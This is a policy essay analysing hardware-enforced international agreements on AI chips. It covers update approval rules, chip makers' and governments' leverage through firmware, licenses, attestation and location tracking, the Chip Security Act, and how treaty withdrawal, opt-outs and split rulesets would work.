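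Governments also try to change approval rules while a dispute is under way. According to unnamed sources cited by Schuler, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the shipping plan. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026) reports that an American transport official warned in February 2026 that the IMO's future was in danger if it adopted decisions without explicit acceptance. A chip agreement could avoid this by fixing the procedure for each type of update before anyone proposes one.

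### Abuse by all approvers together

Requiring a higher majority makes it harder for some approvers to impose a change on the others, but it doesn't protect the public when all the approvers agree. Governments that disagree about most things may all want to suppress leaks, protests or software that hides its users' identity. If they unanimously signed an update under which large clusters would run only models with an approved filter, the procedure would be valid, and people who objected couldn't block the update because their signatures weren't required.

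Ansari warns that central control over computing could help established AI companies shut out competitors, suppress academic and open-source research, and give authoritarian governments another tool. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes the objection further, citing Vipra's argument that governments could monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, and that this is likely because surveillance technologies tend to spread beyond their first use. Countries with few AI chips would have especially little say. Gomes cites a count showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the type of chips used for AI.

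Gomes proposes four safeguards. Several parties would have to authorize enforcement, just as two or more people must authorize the arming of certain nuclear weapons. Independent auditors could read tamper-evident logs of every license and enforcement action. Rules would expire unless renewed. Civil society groups would have formal seats and could challenge decisions before an independent review body.

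The first safeguard does nothing when all the governments agree, and they could renew an abusive rule each time it expired. The logs and the seats would be more useful, because they could expose abuse that the governments wanted to hide. But a review body could only embarrass the approvers unless the chips rejected updates that lacked its consent. In that case, the body would become another approver, with a veto and its own risk of capture.

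Aarne and Petrie take the danger of abuse seriously. They argue that governments should put the mechanisms only in specialized AI chips, never in personal devices, and could write protections into national laws or constitutions. If the chips only report on their use, governments gain no direct power to restrict anyone. The user always knows what a chip is being asked to verify and can refuse, for example if the demand is illegal. For chips that enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie rely on requiring several states to consent and perhaps on a baseline ruleset.

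They also argue that the realistic alternative is some other form of government control. Major governments would adopt such a system only if they believed that AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and if they believed that, they would impose some kind of oversight anyway. The United States already controls exports of AI chips. Shared, auditable hardware might reveal less private information and give other countries more influence than national controls would.

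This defense is fairly convincing for chips that only report, although the right to refuse offers little protection where the government can make any demand legal. It is less convincing for chips that enforce rules. A national ban depends on officials and courts that may resist it, and a company or researcher can sometimes escape it by moving abroad. A ruleset that all major governments had signed would apply in every country, and a small-cluster exemption would protect only work that fits on a few chips.

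Requiring unanimous approval offers some protection if at least one approving country has independent courts and a critical press. A court there could forbid its government to sign an update, which would block the update for everyone, including people in countries without such courts. If only four of five approvals were needed, the other four governments could still pass the update.

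## Leverage of chip makers and their home governments

A court can block an update by forbidding its government to sign it, but only if the chips require that government's signature. Today's AI chips accept firmware from the company that designed them without any government's signature, and that company has to obey the law of its home country.

### What a chip maker controls today

Secure Boot and attestation on Nvidia's H100 both rely on keys fused into the chip at the factory, according to a RAND report cited by Ansari. Nvidia's attestation documentation says that a verifier checks a chip's report by tracing the chip's certificate back to Nvidia, checking with an Nvidia server that the company hasn't revoked it, and comparing the chip's firmware with reference values that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia therefore controls both what the chip will run and whether its reports pass verification.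 But it can't update a chip's firmware by itself, because it publishes updates as files and data center operators decide whether to install them.

American export rules cover software as well as hardware, so sending firmware abroad can require a license. The rules also forbid companies from servicing chips they know were exported illegally. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee points out that a company can break the rules by helping someone else break them.

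The US government can also change the rules for one company by letter. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China, now needed a license. Nvidia told investors six days later and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. By August the government had begun to grant licenses and expected 15 percent of the revenue in return.

It is less clear whether the US government can force a company to sign software. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and a magistrate in New York rejected a similar request. The FBI dropped the first case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on it. Buyers of Chinese chips also worry about government compulsion, because China's 2017 National Intelligence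 Law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work.

### Four powers over a chip abroad

A chip maker can push a signed update that changes anything the firmware controls, including the chip's speed and what it reports. On today's chips, the update takes effect only when the operator installs it, which may take weeks, and an operator who distrusts the maker can refuse. If each update expired after three months, as in some flexHEG designs, the operator would have to accept the next one by then or lose the use of the chip.

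If a chip maker withholds an update, today's chips keep working, but attackers can still exploit their unpatched flaws, and the damage grows over months or years. If each update expired after three months, the chips would stop working within three months.

**Refusing a license.** Today's AI chips don't need a license to run, although some of their software does. Nvidia's software for dividing a chip among several virtual machines gradually slows down any virtual machine that can't obtain a license. According to Ansari, RAND describes a stricter scheme in which a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its license expires. If renewals were refused, a data center whose three-month licenses expired on evenly spread dates would lose about 1 percent of its chips each day and half of them after 45 days. If the licenses all expired on the same date, the data center might have anywhere from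 a day to three months to prepare, depending on when the refusals began.

If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip could still compute, but customers who check attestation would stop trusting it. Suppose an American AI company lets a foreign data center run its model and releases the decryption key only to chips that pass attestation. After a revocation, the chips could not decrypt the model the next time they restarted, which could be within hours. Under a verification-based agreement, the importing state would also lose its evidence of compliance, so a chip maker could make a compliant state appear to be violating the agreement.

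Makers of current chips can already use the first two powers and the last, but a license that controls the whole chip is still a proposal. A maker or its government could bargain over each renewal of such a license, just as approvers could bargain when a ruleset is about to expire.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. In its notice, the agency mentioned American lawmakers' demands for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it named no experts and gave no technical evidence there.

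Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a statement of 5 August titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. About a week later, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate devices placed in the packaging or the servers, so they don't show that the chips themselves could report their location.

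Public evidence does not show that the H20 had a backdoor, but the Chinese government could not easily confirm Nvidia's denial because much of the firmware is secret. Even if the chip had no backdoor when Nvidia sold it, a later signed update could add new functions, so a buyer also has to worry about what Nvidia might do under a future government order.

Nvidia has a good commercial reason to resist a government order to put a backdoor in its chips, since proof of one could cost it most of its foreign sales. That gives buyers some protection, though less if the government can forbid Nvidia to disclose the order.

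### Tracking chips by the speed of light

A trusted server, called a landmark, can check a chip's location without a satellite receiver. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. A signal can't travel faster than the speed of light, c, so a delay of t seconds means that the chip is at most ct/2 away. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out all of mainland China. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be congested. Somebody who extracted the chip's private key could also fake the chip's location by putting the key in a different device near the landmark.

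Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, began as software that operators could choose to install. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it sends data on each chip's health and location to a cloud service run by Nvidia, but cannot disable a chip or change what it does. Jacobs also writes that Nvidia can tell if a chip turns up in a forbidden region, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the company doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data.

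Joining has since become harder to refuse. Tom's Hardware reports that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren*, they will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips to American export officials. The system already covered more than 100,000 chips. No law required Nvidia to impose this requirement, which it announced a day before House committees were due to question its chief executive about Chinese access to its chips. One of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, was under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling to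 China, and denied any wrongdoing.

Reporting a chip's location doesn't give anyone control of the chip, but a small change would make the location check work like a license. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that restrict themselves unless a landmark confirms that they are in an allowed area, so whoever runs the landmark could disable a chip by not responding to it. They suggest that chips could contact landmarks anonymously, or accept a response from any of several states' landmarks. Anonymity would prevent the operator from singling out one company, but the operator could still ignore all anonymous chips.

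### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such tracking compulsory for exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would oblige the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone has diverted the chips. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits, and the department would choose which to require. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, operators could move incriminating items off site before auditors arrive.

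The firmware option matters for the importing state because, if the department chose it, American law would decide part of what Nvidia signs for chips in other countries.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia has not confirmed the remark, and Foster admits that the company never put it in writing. Still, Nvidia's own tracking software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least when chip owners cooperate.

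The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The final version was expected to let companies use either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

The Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a way to do that in a 2027 bill. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the bill would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to check its license before connecting. If the United States alone issued those licenses, it would have the third power over every covered chip in the world.

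### Conditions on sales to China

For now, the United States mostly uses its leverage before a chip leaves the factory. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Trump wanted 25 percent paid to the United States. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 also required independent testing in the United States before shipment and capped sales to China at half of sales to American customers. The tests were meant to confirm how powerful the chips were, but sending chips through an American laboratory would hardly reassure a foreign buyer's government if it feared tampering.

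Permission did not lead quickly to sales. A Commerce official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments. Congress may restrict sales further. Eastland describes a second measure in the defense package that would block sales of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

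The US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, but required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

Under a newer rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, a foreign data center can need an American license before it uses certain chips, even ones already installed, to supply significant computing power to a company based in China, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. This is a legal duty, and the chips don't check compliance. An operator that ignored the rule would keep its current chips running but might never be able to buy more.

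### Two cut-offs

Governments and companies have cut off foreign access to technology without using a hidden switch. On 15 April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. It accused ZTE of lying about how it had disciplined staff after illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and on 9 May, 24 days after the ban, it announced that its main operations had stopped. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The ban was mainly a refusal to supply, since equipment that ZTE had already sold did not shut down.

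Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, shows how quickly a vendor can stop a service. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. An American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, so governments other than a vendor's own can also exert pressure through it.

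Farm machinery offers a closer parallel to disabling a chip. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken almost $5 million worth of John Deere equipment from a dealer in occupied Ukraine, and that someone had locked it remotely before the thieves could use it. Someone worried about smuggled chips would see this as a success, but an importing state might notice that the same lock would work on equipment it had paid for.

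### The home state's case

The American government mainly argues that an export rule does little if officials lose track of a chip at the border. If a military rival gets the chips anyway, the home state loses sales without gaining security. Gomes cites a case in which smugglers used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

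Better control could also lead to more exports. Petrie and colleagues expect that governments would allow larger data centers in less secure countries if the hardware could protect the models and prove its location. Without such features, the home government may refuse the sale, which leaves the importing state with no chips.

Security repairs are another reason to let one company sign alone. When Nvidia's engineers find a serious flaw, they can test and sign a repair without explaining it to anyone. If a foreign ministry had to review the code first, its staff would learn about the flaw before most data centers had fixed it, and a hostile government could attack in the meantime.

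### The importing state's case

An importing state would argue that it has bought the chips and that its hospitals, banks and ministries will depend on them, so a government its citizens can vote out should decide whether the chips run. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement because it concentrates so much geopolitical leverage in one place.

A country that depends on foreign AI chips would find it hard to reduce that dependence. According to figures that Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's AI clusters, China about 15 percent, and all other countries about a tenth. If the country rented computing power abroad instead of buying chips, it would depend on the foreign providers of that computing power.

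American export policy also changes within the working life of a data center. In January 2025 the outgoing administration announced a worldwide system of chip quotas, which its successor withdrew in May. The government began requiring a license to export the H20 in April and had granted one by August. A country that buys chips to use for four years can't know what conditions will apply in the third year, even if it keeps every promise it made when it bought them.

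Both cases are reasonable, and they conflict most over licenses. The home state wants to be able to stop a stolen chip, but the same signature would also stop a chip that the importing state owns, and the importing state doesn't want anyone abroad to have that power.

### Remedies that share the maker's powers

One remedy is to require both the maker and the importing state to sign every update. The importing state could then block a hidden or unwanted change, if its engineers could read the code. The requirement wouldn't stop the maker from withholding a repair. The maker's home state would object that the importing state could also refuse an update that improved tracking.

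Open designs would let the importing state check what it was signing. Britain tried a limited version of this with Huawei, whose telecommunications equipment it used widely. From 2010, a center in Banbury funded by Huawei examined the company's source code, overseen by a board that included British intelligence officials. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the engineers couldn't trace the code they had read to the exact software running in British networks. To check the guarantee processor, Petrie and colleagues would also take sample chips apart and compare them with its published design. An importer that could write its own repair from an open design would still need someone to sign it.

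Jointly held keys would limit the chip maker's control over amendments. If any four of five approvers could sign firmware, the maker could not push a change alone, and the other four could install a repair without it. The factory would also have to issue each chip's identity certificate under a joint key, or the maker could still refuse to vouch for the chip's attestations.

The internet's naming system uses a shared signing key. Since 2010, volunteers from many countries have met about every three months to use the key, which protects the top of the system. Seven volunteers are assigned to each of two sites, and at least three of them must attend. This shows that such a key can work for years. But both sites are in the United States, and the organization that runs them is a Californian nonprofit. The American government could send officers to either building regardless of the volunteers'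 nationalities. A joint key for AI chips would need devices in several countries, so that no host government could seize enough of them to sign or to prevent signing.

Domestic chips would free a country from all four powers if it also controlled the factory and the software. Few countries could manage this for advanced chips, and their companies would probably pay more for slower hardware. Foreign buyers of these chips would depend on the new chip maker's home government instead. Tight American controls may still persuade more governments to try, which would gradually weaken the leverage the controls rely on.

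| Remedy | Unwanted update | Withheld update | Refused license | Refused attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importing state co-signs updates | Blocks it | No help | No help | No help |
| Any one of several states can license | No help | No help | Helps if one state will sign | No help |
| Open designs | Easier to detect | Others can write a repair | No help | No help |
| Jointly held keys | Blocks it unless enough holders agree | Others can sign a repair | Depends on the number needed | Helps if the keys also certify chips |
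| Domestic chips | Moves the power home | Moves the power home | Moves the power home | Helps if others trust the new maker |

### Licenses from any one state or from all

Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operating license could need a signature from any one of several governments, a majority of them, or all of them. To compare these rules, suppose that each of n governments independently refuses a lawful owner with probability r, perhaps because of a quarrel, and licenses a smuggler with probability s, through bribery, carelessness or sympathy.

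If one signature is enough, a lawful owner loses the license only when every government refuses, which has probability rⁿ. A smuggler succeeds if at least one government signs, which has probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If every government must sign, a lawful owner loses the license with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and a smuggler succeeds with probability sⁿ. With five governments and both r and s set at an invented 10 percent, the results are as follows.

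| Signatures needed | Lawful owner refused | Smuggler licensed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Real governments do not decide independently, so the choice of signers may matter more than their number. If all five were American allies, they might refuse an importer together, and the arrangement in the first row would offer it little protection. If the importing state were one of the five, it could license every chip on its own territory, and the home state could no longer stop any of them. A smuggler would also apply first to the government most likely to agree.

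It is also harder to show that nobody has licensed a chip when any one of five governments can license it, because all five have to prove that they haven't signed. If all five must sign, proof from one of them is enough. Petrie and colleagues would like states to be able to prove that chips are unlicensed, so that others could know a data center was idle without inspecting it.

The best compromise may be to require different numbers of signatures for different work. A license to run finished models could need only one of five signatures, so that no single government could shut down a hospital's chips. A license for large training runs could need three of the five, because it is more dangerous in the wrong hands and a delay to training does less immediate harm. The chips would have to tell the two kinds of work apart, which early devices may do badly.

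### Keys already inside the chips

Petrie and colleagues describe a path in which export controls and commercial security bring the first versions of this hardware into use, governments later require it more widely, and an international body takes it over after a crisis. This path is plausible, since Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act already point in that direction. But the agreement would then start with chips that trust only their maker.

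Nvidia would first have to sign the firmware that put its existing chips under four-of-five approval. The American government could delay that signature or attach conditions to it. Nvidia's original key would also remain in the hardware, so the company might later be able to sign another file that took back control. Negotiators could ask Nvidia to destroy its private key once the change was complete, but other governments would have no good way to confirm that no copy survived. Those governments could trust only new chips that had the approvers' keys installed under joint supervision, so they would have to wait for these to replace the existing ones.

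## Withdrawal, opt-outs and split rulesets

A state that dislikes the rules on its chips can leave the agreement, stay in it but refuse one change, or run its chips under different rules. A government that withdraws from most treaties can end their domestic effect by repealing the laws that implemented them. But withdrawing from a treaty does not change the rules its chips enforce. The old approvers could still control the rules in a state's data centers after it has left, and a state that remains a member could have new chips whose rules are controlled by someone else.

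### The law on leaving a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts most of it as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may withdraw in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least 12 months' notice. Negotiators who leave out an exit clause because they can't agree on one therefore make withdrawal harder, and probably cause a dispute over what they meant.

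Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state relying on it must show that nobody foresaw the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms the duties it still has to perform. It can't rely on a change that its own breach caused. Finke suggests that the article might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating such an agreement would foresee that possibility.

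The procedure is also slow. The state must notify the others and normally wait three months. If anyone objects, the parties have another 12 months to settle the dispute before either side can start formal conciliation. The compute used for frontier models would grow more than fivefold in that time if it kept growing at its recent pace.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty takes the wording of its exit clause largely from arms control treaties such as the NPT. Under the NPT's clause, quoted in Kirgis's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2003), a party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance.

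North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

Kirgis, a law professor, thought the missing notice did not necessarily invalidate the withdrawal. The clause requires a state to give notice but doesn't clearly make notice a condition for leaving, so a state harmed by the lack of notice might only have a claim to reparation. It also didn't matter whether the American threats that North Korea cited were real, since each state judges its own supreme interests. A state may have to judge in good faith, but the treaty doesn't appoint anyone to check.

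Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal* (2005), take the stricter view that the Security Council can delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace. They point out that American and Soviet negotiators copied much of the withdrawal clause from a 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, then added the duty to notify the Council and explain. When Brazil complained that this narrowed the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed, citing the Council's responsibility for peace. But China prevented the Council from delaying or forbidding withdrawal in 1993 and 2003. When the three months' notice ran out on 10 April 2003, the Council did not even issue a statement, because China and Russia had blocked it, according to the Acronym Institute.

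NTI says the withdrawal is generally considered to have taken effect that day, although the treaty's members have never declared this. Finke notes that some states, including the United States, still consider North Korea to be violating the treaty. North Korea's UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that his country was not bound by it (AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026)).

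The clause may face another test in Iran. The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026) reports that a member of parliament announced a withdrawal bill in March, during American and Israeli attacks. Parliament and then the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian laws, would have to approve the bill. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a senior member of parliament was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand" in mid-November.

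The legal dispute over North Korea's withdrawal had little practical effect, because its government had expelled the inspectors and controlled its own reactor. A similar dispute over chips that enforce rules would matter far more, because approvers who considered a withdrawal invalid could keep the withdrawing party's chips locked.

### How much notice to give

| Agreement | Notice required | Use of the exit clause |
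|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, disputed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, or longer if the leaver is at war | None |
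| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with no exit for about 14 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement that limits training compute. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, but one frontier data center took only about four, so a longer notice period might leave members bound while the outsider caught up.

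That would be a fairly short period, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. It would need to be shorter if construction became faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the leaver would have to hand over or permanently disable all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making them. They acknowledge that they found no earlier treaty with a withdrawal clause that goes this far. Their notice period gives the other members time to make the leaver harmless, while Finke's is short so that a leaver can respond to an outsider. If the approvers can switch off a leaver's chips, which Finke assumes they can't, the length of the notice period matters less than what happens to the chips when the notice period ends.

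### Free in law but still locked

Suppose state D gives four months' notice on 1 January, and its withdrawal takes effect on 1 May. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention then releases it from any further duty to perform the treaty. But its chips still enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, require signatures from four of five approvers to accept any change, and need a new license every three months.

If the other approvers stop licensing D's chips on the day it gives notice, even a chip with a fresh license will stop around the beginning of April. D would lose its data centers a month before it was free to leave, while it was still keeping its promises. If the others keep licensing the chips until 1 May, most of the chips will run for part of the summer, but D still can't train the larger model, which may have been its reason for leaving.

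The law doesn't clearly settle who is right. Article 70 also preserves any "legal situation" the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. The remaining approvers could argue that locked chips are such a situation. D could reply that a lock that still restricts it has the same effect as the duty that ended. The lawyers who wrote the Vienna Convention had no reason to consider equipment that keeps enforcing a treaty, so negotiators would have to cover it in their own treaty.

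Proposals on withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) could help those writing withdrawal rules for AI chips. Bunn and Rhinelander report that in 2004 France wanted any state leaving the NPT to return nuclear materials, facilities and technology it had acquired from others as a member. Germany wanted everything a state had obtained because of its membership to stay under inspection and in peaceful use forever. It also wanted to bar states from leaving while they were breaking the treaty.

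The argument for these proposals is that suppliers relied on the buyer's promise. A state that could buy AI chips only because they were locked would likewise have a weak claim to have them unlocked, though its claim would be much stronger for chips it had made itself. Bunn and Rhinelander found it unclear what North Korea would have had to give up, because its main reactor copied a published British design and the uranium probably came from its own mines.

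### Four ways to design an exit

The approvers could prepare a release key, a signed file that removes the rules from the chips of a party that withdraws. If D could use the file at any time, the rules on its chips would bind it no more tightly than an agreement that relies on reporting. The chips should therefore also require a certificate that D gave notice four months earlier. Another approver would have to sign the certificate, since D could lie. If all the others had to sign, any one of them could keep D from leaving by refusing. If one signature were enough, D could probably leave, but an ally could backdate the certificate so that D could leave early.

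The same certificate could unlock everyone else's chips on the same day. Otherwise D could start a large training run while its rivals were still bound by the rules.

A second design would let the leaver's chips fall back to a baseline ruleset. In a third, enforcement would end on every chip on a fixed date, perhaps five years after the agreement began, unless the chip owner's government signed an extension. By contrast, the update lifetimes discussed earlier shut a chip down when they run out.

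The strictest design has no release, so the chips are useful only to members. Scher and colleagues mention several ways to achieve this. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centers, every chip could require licenses from several parties, or members could keep important data centers in other countries, whose governments could seize them. Their draft, which they describe as using minimal deterrents, includes none of these.

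| Design | Effect on joining | Effect on leaving | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after notice | Encourages it, since a state can get its chips back | Makes it slow but possible | Everyone prepares to race once one state gives notice |
| Fallback rules | Suits states that mostly run finished models | Costs the leaver its frontier research | Nobody can force the leaver to repair a flaw in the fallback |
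| Timed expiry | Encourages it if the date is fairly near | Gives states a reason to wait | Everyone prepares to race on the same date |
| No release | Discourages it, especially for states with many chips | Makes it extremely costly | States keep unlocked chips in reserve or look for ways to break the locks |

A state's promise is more believable if the state would lose a lot by withdrawing, but fewer states will make a promise on those terms. For a first agreement, the easiest withdrawal rule to accept seems to be one that lets any state give notice and then, after a set period, unlocks every party's chips at the same time. No state would be trapped, and the one leaving would get no head start. This rule would do little to stop a government that had decided it wanted a race.

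### Refusing one change

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention, a state can normally withdraw only from a whole treaty. It can refuse an amendment more easily. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it under Article 40, and the old text continues to apply between them and any state that refuses.

Article 41 also lets some members change the treaty among themselves, as long as they don't harm the other members' rights or undermine the treaty's purpose. A and B could therefore adopt a lower compute limit for their own chips, but probably not a higher one.

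Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government can exempt itself from a change to the catch rules by objecting within 90 days. If one does, the others get more time to object, so none has to accept a limit that a competitor has just refused. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the 1982 ban on commercial whaling. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, Japan after the United States had threatened its access to American fishing waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In recent years it has caught roughly 400 to 600 minke whales a year.

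The ban survived the exemption. Whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, and the commercial catch is now a small fraction of that, although scarce whales and falling demand explain much of the decline. Norway, which can still use its exemption, remains a member of the convention, perhaps for that reason. Japan had given up its exemption and went on hunting under permits for scientific research. The lack of an opt-out helped drive it to leave the convention in 2019, and it then resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

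However, other countries still protect whales by not hunting them, even though Norway hunts them. But if a limit on training compute is meant to ensure that nobody trains a certain kind of model, one exempt state with a leading developer could defeat its purpose. That state's rivals would then want exemptions too, and a procedure that gave them extra time to object would make exemptions easy to get.

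Civil aviation shows how states can limit the effects of another state's exemption. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards as annexes. A state that can't comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the other members. Those members have to recognize a foreign aircraft's safety certificate only if it was issued under rules at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, so if a state exempts itself, other states may refuse to let its planes land. States can't exempt themselves from the rules of flight over the high seas, where planes from many countries share the same airspace.

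This system has lasted for eight decades and has 193 members, which suggests that exemptions needn't undermine a regime if others can see them and refuse to deal with the exempt state. But many governments have failed to report their differences, which makes exemptions harder to see. Attestation could help, because other states' chips could be programmed not to exchange models or share a training run with chips that attested to an old version of the rules.

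That refusal would hurt a country whose companies sell AI services abroad. It would do less to restrain a government that wanted to train a powerful model at home for its own army to use there. Opt-outs therefore seem reasonably safe for installation dates, test methods and reporting formats, but dangerous for the compute limit. If approvers allowed an opt-out from the limit, it should cover only chips already registered in the exempt state. Otherwise developers elsewhere could move their largest runs there.

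### How a ruleset could split

An opt-out leaves every chip with the same list of approvers, whereas a rule fork is a lasting split in which groups of chips enforce different rulesets signed by different approvers.

Existing chips can't easily split by accident, because under a four-of-five rule two conflicting updates could both pass only if at least three approvers signed both. A split is more likely to begin with new chips, or with the approvers agreeing to separate and signing a different file for each group. Suppose A, B and C want to lower the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, while D and E want to keep it at 10²⁶. With new chips, the split could happen as follows.

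1. Neither side can get four signatures, so the old limit stays in force.
2. D and E order new chips that store only their two public keys, and both must sign any update.
3. The older chips in D and E still need licenses from the original approvers. As the new chips replace them, D and E need those licenses less and less.
4. A, B and C respond by installing their own list of three approvers on new chips, with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.
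5. A chip from one bloc asks a chip from the other to attest to its ruleset. The answer carries a valid signature, but the first chip doesn't trust the approvers behind it and refuses to connect.

A company with data centers in both blocs could then no longer split a training run between them. Moving a finished model from one bloc to the other would also be difficult, because guarantee processors would not release the decryption key to a chip that failed attestation.

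If a developer did move a model from one bloc to the other, the receiving chips would have no trusted record of its training. If they treated it as new outside data, they would set its compute count to zero, and the developer could train it up to the full limit in one bloc and then do the same in the other. The chips in A, B and C could instead assume that any model from D and E had used 10²⁶ FLOP. That would prevent the reset, but if the chips also blocked all use of models above their own limit, a hospital in A could not run a harmless program from D.

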